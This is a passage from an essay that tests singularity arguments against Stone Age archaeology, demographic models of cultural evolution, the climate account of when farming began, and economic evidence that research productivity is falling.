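The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in their 2000 paper *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that most of the supposedly new behaviors had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places, and that people later carried them to Europe. The apparent revolution would then mark the arrival of immigrants, not a burst of invention.

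The dates that Colagè and d'Errico give mostly support this view. People were selecting pigments 500,000 years ago, wearing natural objects as beads 140,000 years ago, burying their dead 120,000 years ago and engraving abstract patterns 110,000 years ago. They began painting recognizable things only about 45,000 years ago. These changes were spread over more than 400,000 years, so the revolution was hardly sudden, although far more innovations date from the last 100,000 years than from any earlier period of that length.

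Neanderthal tools also cast doubt on the idea that modern humans had a unique talent for technology. Scientific American reports that these tools took nine to 13 steps to make, within the range for modern human tools of the time. Some Neanderthal spear points were more complicated than the blades modern humans made in the same period.

The archaeologist John Shea doubts that there was a general trend toward modern behavior. In 2011, he compared stone tools from East African sites between roughly 250,000 and 6,000 years old. He found wide variation throughout the period but no point at which people switched from a primitive way of making tools to a modern one. He thinks archaeologists should study how flexibly people behaved instead of looking for the moment they became modern.

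Paige used Shea's classification to count the kinds of tools and cores at 1,195 sites, and his results only partly agree with Shea's view. The most varied collection, from Twin Rivers in Zambia, is about 200,000 years old and has 17 kinds, one more than any collection from the last 12,000 years. But the median number of kinds in a collection rose from three before 800,000 years ago to five between about 770,000 and 12,000 years ago, and has been eight since then.

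Some innovations also disappeared. The cave painting of France and Spain lasted for thousands of years and then ended, and Renfrew notes that later generations seem to have lost other innovations too. Lists of first appearances leave out such losses, so they can make progress look steadier than it was.

Research on the spread of modern humans into Eurasia also suggests gradual change. A team led by Seiji Kadowaki measured how efficiently toolmakers turned stone into cutting edge over 50,000 years and six cultural phases, as Knudson (2024) reports in *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology*. If a technological revolution had allowed people to spread, efficiency should have risen before or during the migration. It rose mainly afterward, when people began making very small blades. The people who left Africa may have had other technological advantages, but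 more efficient use of stone does not seem to have been one of them.

### What has not survived

Nearly all the evidence for the first three million years is stone, because stone lasts. The anthropologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that people could have built up knowledge about wooden structures, ropes or nets before 600,000 years ago without leaving any trace. Paige and Perreault also acknowledge that early toolmakers may have had complex ways of finding food or organizing their groups that archaeologists cannot detect.

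Some evidence suggests that much is missing from the archaeological record. According to Arizona State University, people in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago, used hafted tools to shape logs for wooden structures. Colagè and d'Errico cite research on present-day African foragers, whose possessions would leave few lasting signs of symbolic behavior. A future archaeologist with only those remains might wrongly conclude that the foragers had no art or ritual.

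Older objects have had more time to decay, which could make later progress look faster than it was. Colagè and d'Errico report that Kelly, Mackie and Kandel tested whether this explains the sharp rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago, and concluded that differences in preservation could not account for it. Their result concerns one kind of object in a fairly recent period, so we can't use it to estimate how many ropes and baskets people were making a million years ago.

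The loss of wooden and fiber objects could hide many small improvements, but probably not changes as large as those of the last 10,000 years. Fields, cities and furnaces leave durable remains, and archaeologists have found none from before the end of the last ice age. Stone tools also improved very slowly, although people depended on them every day.

### The sapient paradox

Renfrew calls the long delay before farming the "sapient paradox". In a summary for a 2013 conference, CARTA's *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, he asked why, if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago, rapid cultural development began only about 10,000 years ago. He argues that people's innate abilities have changed little since they left Africa, so a child born 60,000 years ago would have been much like one born today. In his view, genes therefore cannot explain why people began living in cities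 only recently.

Renfrew divides the human past into a "speciation phase", in which our species evolved, and a "tectonic phase" (from a Greek word for carpenter), in which people transformed the material world. The length of the delay depends on when each phase begins and ends, and he has moved the boundary. In his 2005 lecture, the tectonic phase started with the migration out of Africa, 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. By 2013, he was starting it with farming, which leaves a gap of about 190,000 years after the origin of the species.

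A later date for modern brains would shorten the gap. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes that brains were already as large as ours 300,000 years ago, but their shape reached its present range only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody has shown that this change in shape affected how people thought, but if it did, the gap may have been as short as 25,000 years.

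Donald considers whether there was a delay at all. During the supposed delay, people built boats, learned to navigate, improved their tools, and began to paint and sculpt. Renfrew's second phase could reasonably start with the first boats or the first painted caves, in which case progress would look more gradual. Donald still agrees with Renfrew's main point that change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago, and that there is no evidence of a major change in the brain since our species emerged that might explain it.

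## Why tools and language did not bring quick progress, and what that shows

The slow pace of the Stone Age raises a serious objection to the singularity argument. Stone tools helped people make better tools, and language let them pass on what they had learned, so both should have made every later invention easier. Kurzweil relies on the same feedback. Yet about three million years of very slow change followed the first stone tools, and at least 39,000 years passed between language and farming. If tools and language did not bring rapid progress, a new aid to thought, such as AI, need not bring it either.

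Language is the more troubling example. Roodman suspects that before language, designs such as the handaxe spread no faster than their inventors' descendants did. He calls language the first "arbitrarily expressive medium" on Earth since DNA, which is one reason he starts his output series after language appeared. But if language removed such a severe limit on the spread of ideas, it is surprising that growth stayed slow for about another 30,000 years.

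Writing had no obvious effect on growth either. In Roodman's figures, world output grew by only about 0.1 percent a year between the year 1 and 1700, thousands of years after writing began. The data are too coarse to show a small effect, but a growth explosion would almost certainly be visible.

The objection is an analogy, so its strength depends on why progress was slow. The delay is strong evidence about what a new aid to thought would do today if new ideas always take a very long time to produce results, but weak evidence if tiny populations or a hostile climate held people back.

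### Small and scattered populations

A small population may struggle even to keep the skills it has. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) modeled a group in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, through luck or experiment. The best learner in a large group will probably surpass the old expert and become the person everyone else copies, but in a small group even the best learner will probably fall short, so the skill gradually decays.

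The average change in skill per generation is

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if N, the number of people who learn from one another, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, β is how much the copies vary, and 0.577 is Euler's constant. Skills that are harder to copy have a higher ratio of α to β, and raising that ratio by one multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7.

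| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,551 |

If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, it will start to lose a skill with a ratio of 8 but keep improving one with a ratio of 6. People may reinvent the harder skill many times, but it will decay each time.

Henrich developed the model to explain Tasmania, which Kremer had used as an example of slow progress in a small population. Henrich argues that the Tasmanians actually lost technology after the sea cut them off from Australia. There were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived, and Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them could have learned a given skill from one another. They had only about 24 kinds of tools and other equipment. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and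 spear-throwers.

At Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there were fifteen, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared from the record. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time, although they may have come from the stomachs of seals and not from fishing. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for simpler skills.

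The cold climate does not seem to explain the Tasmanians' small toolkit. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar climate farther from the equator but had bows, barbed spears, nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger populations to the north.

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*. They simulated many small groups whose members learned first from a parent and then, in some cases, from a more skilled adult, with some people moving between groups. Once there were more than about 50 groups, adding more hardly increased the average skill. How densely the groups were packed and how far people moved mattered more. When one half of the simulated world was ten times as densely populated as the other,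 people in the denser half consistently built up more skill, even though the two halves were in contact.

They then used genetic data to estimate the population density of Europe 45,000 years ago, when art and complex tools became common there, and calculated when other regions had reached the same density. They estimated that sub-Saharan Africa reached it about 101,000 years ago, not long before similar behavior first appeared there. Low density could therefore explain, without any late change in the brain, why people with modern bodies took so long to behave in modern ways.

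The theory fit the evidence less well elsewhere. It predicted that southern Asia would change about 52,000 years ago and northern and central Asia about 40,000 years ago, but the archaeological dates were about 30,000 and 22,000 years ago. The genetic data also showed no fall in Africa's population when many of its innovations disappeared, between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago. The European threshold was very uncertain because it came from an effective population (a genetic measure, usually much smaller than the number of people alive) of 2,905, with a plausible range from 280 to almost 16,000.

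### Testing the effect of population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both models in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They point out that children in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents. If people copy only their parents, or do what most others do, the models no longer link population size to skill. Henrich had partly anticipated this objection by showing that if people copy the expert some of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change more slowly but the number of learners needed stays the same. His result therefore depends on people seeking out experts at least some of the time. One study found that people in Fiji do this, but research on other societies has found different habits.

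The objection about Tasmania is harder for Henrich to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They kept making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. If a small population loses its hardest skills first, the bone points should have outlasted the baskets. Henrich can reply that the toolkit was still far smaller than the one on the mainland, but he admits that the Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools. He also calls the canoes crude, while Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy.

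Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on technology. In two of these, one of 10 groups in Oceania and one of 45 small-scale food-producing societies, larger populations had more complex technology. In the other six, they did not, and in four of those six, complexity was related only to environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. The two positive results may instead arise because larger societies have more specialists, who can spend more time mastering difficult crafts.

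In a reply, *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) cite a laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and others in which people played a computer game in groups of different sizes. The larger groups were better at keeping complex skills. An experiment can rule out differences in climate or specialization, which field studies cannot easily do. But a short game with a few players shows only that group size can have this effect, not how much of the Stone Age delay it explains. Isolation and small populations probably slowed progress somewhat, but the evidence that they were the main cause is weak.

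Even if Henrich is right, his formula does not imply a mathematical singularity. Skill gained per generation rises with the logarithm of the population, N, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount to that gain, about 2.3β. Suppose each unit of skill raises the number of people the land can feed by a fixed percentage. Each tenfold increase in population would then add a fixed amount to the population growth rate, whereas in Kremer's simplest model it multiplies the rate by ten. Under Henrich's formula, population would therefore follow a double exponential curve, which does not reach infinity in finite time.

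### An unstable climate

People began farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age ended, about 11,600 years ago. *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) proposes that climate explains the timing. The Pleistocene is the epoch of the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period since. Ice cores from Greenland show that during the last ice age the climate often changed abruptly, with spells of unusual warmth or cold that lasted only a decade or two. Off the coast of California, water temperatures fluctuated by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene.

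During the last ice age, floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could switch to whichever plants were doing well, but farmers who depended on a few crops would have faced crippling losses in most years. Plants also grew less because the air contained less carbon dioxide, about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene. Once the climate stabilized, farming could support more people on the same land, and farmers gradually displaced or absorbed their foraging neighbors.

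The Natufians, who lived in the Levant, provide some evidence for this account. They settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley during a warm period that began about 14,500 years ago. When an unstable cold period called the Younger Dryas began, they went back to moving from place to place. Their successors domesticated the same plants after warmth and stability returned. Some archaeologists instead think the hardship of the Younger Dryas pushed people into their first attempts at cultivation. Richerson and his coauthors object that about 15 similar cold spells earlier in the ice age had not led to farming anywhere.

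Earlier warm periods are a problem for the theory. The one that began about 130,000 years ago shows no sign of farming, though some records suggest that its climate was stable for 10,000 years. Richerson and his coauthors think people at that time probably lacked the mental or cultural abilities that farming required. If so, climate was only part of the explanation. A favorable climate was not enough in the Holocene either, since foragers in Australia and much of western North America had one for more than 10,000 years without taking up farming.

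Researchers also disagree about which feature of the climate mattered. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* attributes the invention of farming to more seasonal climates, which gave people a reason to store food for the lean months.

Climate explains the late start of farming much better than it explains the slow improvement of stone tools, because hunters do not depend on crops. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) even suggest in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that rapid climate changes helped people compete with lions and wolves, because people could change their habits faster than other predators could evolve. They call the late Pleistocene a "great puzzle".

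Slow population growth cannot explain that puzzle. A population that starts at 1 percent of what the land can support, and can grow by up to 1 percent a year, reaches 99 percent in only about 920 years. Something else must have kept down the number of people the land could support. Richerson and his coauthors suggest that better weapons sometimes let people multiply until they had killed too much of their prey, after which both the population and its technology collapsed. They admit that parts of this account may be "rank speculation".

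The climate theory weakens the objection, because it means farming came late for reasons unrelated to the power of language. But it also weakens the argument for a singularity. If the climate was holding farming back, some of the acceleration over the last 10,000 years came from a single change in climate rather than from earlier progress speeding up later progress, so that part of the acceleration gives no reason to expect more.

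### Missing prerequisites and slow biological change

Many inventions are impossible until people have made several others. Henrich describes how foragers in Tierra del Fuego made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. They made four of the tools only for this purpose. Even someone with perfect command of language could not have invented such an arrow without most of these techniques.

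A society with few techniques has few ways to combine them. Five techniques form 10 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. If a fixed share of all pairs led to new inventions, the number of techniques would grow hyperbolically, very slowly at first and then faster and faster. Most combinations are useless, and the useful share may shrink as people find the obvious ones. But the example shows that progress can start very slowly even without outside obstacles.

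People also need a reason to invent. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2011), Shea thinks people made sophisticated tools when their surroundings required such tools and they had earlier techniques to build on. He notes that supposedly modern behavior appeared in some regions and then vanished for long periods, which would be strange if it had resulted from a permanent improvement in people's abilities.

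Richard Klein takes the opposite view. According to Stone Pages, he attributes modern behavior to a genetic change in the brain about 50,000 years ago. Powell and his coauthors object that people had already spread out of Africa by then, so the change would have had to travel around the world afterward. A change that recent also could not explain the much earlier finds in southern Africa.

A gradual change is more plausible. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that people evolved the capacity for cumulative culture over several hundred thousand years and developed complex societies only later. Even after that, genes may sometimes have slowed cultural change. For example, dairying became more useful as populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults.

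The part of the objection about tools is considerably weaker because the first toolmakers had much smaller brains than ours. Brains reached their present size only about 300,000 years ago, so roughly nine-tenths of the time since the first stone tools is a poor test of what tools can do for minds like ours. The delay after language is a better test, especially if language is only 50,000 or 135,000 years old.

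### Does the slow start fit the growth curves?

A slow start is exactly what hyperbolic growth predicts. With k equal to 1 and a singularity in 2027, each doubling takes half the time left:

| Date | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | 1.65 million years |
| 1 million years ago | 500,000 years |
| 300,000 years ago | 150,000 years |
| 50,000 years ago | 25,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE | 6,000 years |
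| 1 CE | 1,000 years |

A style of toolmaking that lasted a million years is consistent with hyperbolic growth, which is very slow at first. Early population growth was, if anything, slower than the curve predicts. The 1960 doomsday formula gives about 205,000 people a million years ago and 16 million in 10,000 BCE, while Kremer's figures, which are little better than guesses, are 125,000 and 4 million.

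This does not make the Stone Age good evidence for a singularity in 2027. If the singularity came 10,000 years later, the doubling time 300,000 years ago would have been 155,000 years, which archaeologists could not distinguish from 150,000. Language also has no special role in a smooth hyperbola. If language greatly increased the rate of invention, growth should have risen above the earlier curve, and there is no sign of this in the data. Roodman's more elaborate model also fits the slow start badly, since growth rarely takes off when the model starts a million years ago.

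Human population cannot always have grown at a constant rate. If it had always doubled about every 1,700 years, its average pace between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BCE would have descended from a single couple living about 36,000 years earlier. But people had already spread well beyond Africa by then. The Stone Age therefore rules out many writers' view that progress has always been exponential.

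A model with jumps can easily fit the delay, because each growth mode can last as long as needed to fit the data. But each jump then needs a separate cause. A more stable climate is a plausible cause of farming, but it cannot explain the next jump. Neither language nor writing has its own growth mode in Hanson's model, so the model gives little reason to expect a new aid to thought to start one.

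All these comparisons use population or output because nobody has a good measure of early progress itself. Richerson and his coauthors wrote in 2009 that archaeologists did not seem to estimate rates of cultural change. Most archaeologists had the impression that culture had evolved faster and faster, but they did not really know. Paige and Perreault's later counts of toolmaking steps are too sparse to show whether it did.

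### Better brains or shared culture?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a lesson from prehistory that is much more favorable to a singularity. Human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that no number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of a human. He attributes most of the difference to how the brain works. He thinks humans would have evolved much sooner if all it took was quadrupling the brain size of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours.

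Natural selection turned an ape's brain into ours in a few million years, and it did not need vastly longer for each further improvement. Yudkowsky infers that modest changes to a brain can bring large gains in ability, and that these gains do not diminish steeply. In a separate summary of the paper, he adds that hominid brains grew because extra brain tissue became more valuable for survival, presumably as the brain's wiring improved. If he is right, progress in prehistory was slow because evolution is slow, and engineers might improve a machine's mind much faster.

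Hanson disagreed in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thinks the important change was that humans became able to share and accumulate what they learned, and that culture produced most of the progress after that. A lone human without anyone else's knowledge would be much less impressive. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) similarly attributes human cleverness to information that communities share over generations, not to innate brainpower. Tasmania fits this view, whatever caused the difference, because people on opposite sides of a strait had the same kind of brain but very different technology.

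In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope estimates how much faster culture is than evolution. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution gets one update per generation. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. He concludes that the rise of humans is a bad guide to AI, because it depended on this unusual gap in speed.

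The archaeological record shows nothing like that speed for most of our species' history. Pope's estimate treats everything people pass on as an advance, but culture can transmit an enormous amount of information while adding almost nothing new. A child who learned to make a handaxe, for example, was mostly learning what the parents already knew.

Neither side can easily explain the delay. People had large brains and culture long before farming, so the two together were not enough for rapid progress. Hanson's explanation fits the last 10,000 years better, because knowledge can keep accumulating after brains stop changing. But it does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim about improving minds, which remains untested because natural selection never improved brains quickly.

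### Which versions of the argument suffer

The objection most weakens the claim that feedback alone guarantees rapid progress. Kurzweil is right that people use existing tools to make new ones, but toolmakers were already doing this more than a million years ago. Feedback can exist and still be too weak to produce noticeable change within a lifetime. Estimating its current strength requires modern evidence.

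The delay does less harm to the case for a mathematical singularity, because hyperbolic growth has to start slowly. The explanations for the delay are a bigger problem. One is a change in climate, which happened only once, and another is Henrich's model, in which growth never becomes infinite.

The delay between the arrival of tools and language and rapid progress does little to weaken the case for Vinge's singularity. Tools and language helped minds no better than ours, so the delay does not show how quickly greater-than-human intelligence would change the world. The delay would matter only if such an intelligence faced similar obstacles, such as having to wait for materials, experiments or other inventions.

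The objection is mainly a reason to doubt forecasts of when a growth explosion will come. Several of the old obstacles are much weaker now. Billions of people can learn from one another, and written records preserve skills that a small band would have lost. Software can be copied perfectly, which would reduce α in Henrich's formula to zero. But it would also reduce β to zero, so improvements would have to come from deliberate research instead of lucky mistakes. People would still need time to test new technology, build the equipment for it and reorganize their work around it. Any new delay should be much shorter than 39,000 years, but even one a thousandth as long would last about four decades.

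## The feedback between people and ideas, and why growth stopped accelerating

Economists use a short equation to describe how existing technology affects later invention. The equation also suggests how growth could accelerate for a long time and then stop accelerating.

### The ideas equation

The equation starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. The economist Paul Romer's work on this property of ideas helped win him a Nobel Prize. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains that a million workers need a million computers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person. Because everyone can benefit when one person thinks of something useful, Kremer's theory predicts that a larger population will make faster progress.

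Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers, meaning anyone who looks for new ideas. Technology then grows at the rate

g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant that measures how good people are at research. The exponent λ allows for wasted effort, since two teams may make the same discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41 percent.

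The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can produce falls by a factor of 2^β. It stays the same if β is 0, halves if β is 1, and falls to an eighth if β is 3.

### When food limits the population

Before the Industrial Revolution, better harvests mostly led to more people. Fewer children died and families grew, until the larger population consumed most of the gain. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, quotes H. G. Wells's complaint that humanity spent the gifts of science on "a mere insensate multiplication of the common life". But the larger population also included more potential inventors.

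Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the population by θ percent, and that a fixed share of people are inventors. L is then proportional to A^θ, and the equation becomes

g ∝ A^(θλ − β)

Growth accelerates if θλ is greater than β. The table shows what happens when θ and λ are both 1 and technology starts out growing by 0.1 percent a year.

| Doublings of technology so far | Growth if β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
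|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 8 | 25.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.006% |

When β is 0, growth follows Kremer's simplest model and almost exactly matches the 1960 doomsday formula. When β is 0.5, growth accelerates more slowly but still reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's estimate of B for world output, 0.55, corresponds to a β of 0.45. The 25.6 percent growth rate is only theoretical, because no human population can grow that fast.

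The equation also assumes that δ stays constant, which Mokyr gives good reason to doubt. He argues that inventors before 1700 rarely knew why their techniques worked, in a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". People in the West began using water power in the first century BCE but improved it only slowly for almost two thousand years. Progress suddenly sped up in the 18th century, when engineers began to use mathematics and better experiments. In the equation, this is a rise in δ, which would raise growth even if the population stayed the same. Someone using a model based only on population would wrongly attribute that acceleration to population.

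### When population grows at its own pace

Now suppose that food no longer limits the population, and the number of researchers grows at a fixed rate n whatever happens to technology. Growth can be steady only if the additional researchers exactly make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. L^λ grows at the rate λn and A^β at the rate βg, so the two balance when

g = λn/β

If λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology eventually grows by 5 percent a year when β is 0.2, by 1 percent when β is 1, and by 0.33 percent when β is 3. In each case, growth that starts faster or slower moves toward that rate over time.

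The adjustment can take a very long time. Jones considers an economy whose technology is growing by 2 percent a year but whose long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth falls halfway, to 1.5 percent, in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years to do so if β is 0.2. In the second case, people would see little slowdown in their lifetimes.

If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still improves, but ever more slowly, and its growth rate falls toward zero. If technology initially grows 1 percent a year and β is 3, the first doubling takes 233 years and the second takes another 1,867. At a steady 1 percent, each doubling would take about 70 years.

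In this case, growth keeps accelerating only if β is exactly zero, because the growth rate then rises in step with L^λ. Kurzweil expects rising investment to produce this kind of acceleration, so his law holds only if ideas don't get harder to find, a condition economists can test.

### How the demographic transition broke the loop

As countries became richer, their death rates fell, and population grew faster than ever before. Birth rates then fell too, completing what is called the demographic transition. The world population growth rate has more than halved since its peak in the 1960s. Better technology no longer brings more people, so θ has fallen to zero or below.

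The blogger Scott Alexander, who credits most of his argument to Christiano, concluded that this change "cancelled" the singularity. The time the world economy took to double had been falling for thousands of years, but it stopped falling around 1960, when population growth also stopped accelerating. Until then, a richer world had more food, more people and therefore more inventors. Afterward, extra wealth mostly went into higher incomes and machines such as tractors, which can replace farmhands but cannot invent anything. A rich society can still get more researchers by sending more people to college, but only until it runs out of suitable people.

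In this account, incomes rose during the Industrial Revolution because output had begun to grow faster than the population could, without any break in the trend of total output. Mokyr similarly describes rising productivity and the pressure of population on land as opposing forces, with productivity the stronger after 1800.

The explanation is appealing because it gives a single cause for two changes that happened at about the same time. But Alexander exaggerates how regular the earlier trend was. He wrote that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome could have extrapolated it to the early 21st century, whereas Yakovenko found that extrapolating population growth from before 1700 led to the year 3130.

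The timing is also a problem, because American incomes stopped accelerating about 90 years before the supposed cancellation. By Jones's figures, they have grown by a steady 2 percent or so a year for about 150 years. World output could keep accelerating for longer because world population growth was still rising and many poorer countries were adopting existing technology.

Fewer births cannot be the whole explanation either, because the number of researchers kept growing after the 1960s. It grew much faster than the population, as governments and companies hired more scientists and engineers. If the growth of ideas depended only on how many people were looking for them, it should have kept accelerating. Ideas must also have become harder to find, or the new researchers must have been less effective.

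If fewer births did break the feedback loop, machines that can do research might restore it, because a richer world could buy more of them without waiting for children to grow up.

### Has progress doubled every decade?

Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If this means that the percentage growth rate of output doubles, it is clearly false, because growth of 2 percent a year in 1870 would then have reached about 65,000 percent by 2020.

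It could also mean that the amount added each year doubles every decade. This is a fairer test, because it requires growth of only 7.2 percent a year. American incomes have actually grown about 2 percent a year, so the amount added each year has doubled about every 35 years.

Productivity growth has recently been faster than in the 2010s, but it is still far below 7.2 percent. The table shows the growth of output per hour in American nonfarm businesses, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

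| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 4.9% |

The 4.9 percent is the highest figure since 2020, but single quarters vary widely, and the Bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent. Over nearly seven years, growth has almost exactly matched its average since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered from a weak period but has not yet reached a higher level.

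Even the steady 2 percent growth in output per person may not last, because much of it came from changes that cannot continue forever. Jones divides American growth since the 1950s into these parts:

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Why it has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |
| More education | 0.5 | People can spend only so many years in school |
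| Larger population | 0.3 | No limit in the model |
| People in jobs that suit them better | 0.3 | Gains end when everyone has the right job |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100 percent |

The average American had about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, but the shares of young people finishing high school and college have changed little since the 1990s. The gain from better job matches comes largely from less discrimination against women and Black Americans. Once all such gains end, only population growth remains, which supplies less than a fifth of the total in this calculation.

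Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that a 1 percent increase in the number of researchers eventually raises income by a third of a percent, and he suspects that official figures leave out a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of business. The exact division is therefore uncertain, but schooling and employment certainly have limits.

The economist Robert Gordon thinks growth has already slowed for good. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he calls the century from 1870 to 1970 unique, because many of its inventions "could happen only once". For example, a city can get running water for the first time only once. According to Gordon's figures, as Mokyr reports them, total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) grew by 1.03 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.4 percent a year from 2004 to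 2014.

Gordon's figures are good evidence of a slowdown during that decade, but weaker evidence of a permanent one. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, though this measure also rises when companies buy more equipment. His list of great inventions has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because great inventions are easier to recognize a century later. Someone in 1870 could have made a similar argument about railroads and the telegraph.

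### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption that β is zero. The paper measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant, and more researchers would bring faster growth.

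Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling about every two years of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Growth stayed close to 35 percent a year for four decades, but keeping it there eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2010 makes chips about 740,000 times as dense. Since the number of researchers rose 18-fold while growth stayed constant, 740,000^β must equal 18 if λ is 1, which gives a β of about 0.2.

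Kurzweil is right that computing improved exponentially, but it did so because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, far faster than any population can grow for long. If ideas had not become harder to find (β = 0), the same hiring would have made growth 18 times as fast by the end of the period.

Research productivity fell in the other cases too. The table shows a cautious version of the results, in which Bloom and his coauthors assumed that research effort grew one percentage point a year less than in their main estimates.

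| Case | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.1% | 2.5 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 0.2 |
| Productivity in semiconductors | 1975–2011 | 4.6% | 0.3 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields, two measures of research | 1969–2009 | 5.2% and 8.9% | 3.8 and 6.4 |

The average researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by 4.1 percent a year, so in 2015 it was only about 3 percent of what it had been in 1930. The main estimates of β that Jones gives are about 3 for the whole economy and around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

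Chips have the lowest β in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the whole economy, because β measures the fall relative to how much the technology improved, and chips improved enormously.

A β of 3 doesn't necessarily rule out the acceleration of earlier centuries. Growth in the first table slows down whenever β is above 1, but that table assumes that θ is 1, and θ can be higher when land is scarce. Suppose 1 percent more farmers increase the harvest by two-thirds of a percent. Food per person then falls by only a third of a percent, so a 1 percent improvement in technology can support about 3 percent more people. This makes θ about 3, and if λ is 1, growth accelerates as long as β is below 3. The modern estimate is right at that limit, and nobody has measured β for the ancient world, so the feedback between people and ideas could have been either strong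 or very weak.

### What the falling figures mean

Most of the dispute over these findings is about how to interpret them. A review published by the OECD found considerable agreement about the data. A constant research effort has generally not been enough to keep technology improving by a constant percentage.

Whether this means ideas are getting harder to find depends partly on how we measure progress. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, American corn yields rose by about 38.5 bushels every 20 years between 1970 and 2021. That is a 48 percent increase if the starting yield is 80 bushels, but only 24 percent if it is 160, so steady growth in bushels is slowing growth in percentage terms. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the question of why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

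Kurzweil's claim is about exponential growth, so percentage gains are the right benchmark for it. Whether absolute improvements also get harder depends on β. If β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips, each percentage gain gets harder but each additional transistor gets easier to add. If β is above 1, equal absolute improvements get harder too. With β estimated at 3 for the whole economy, the same absolute improvement takes four times as much research each time technology doubles.

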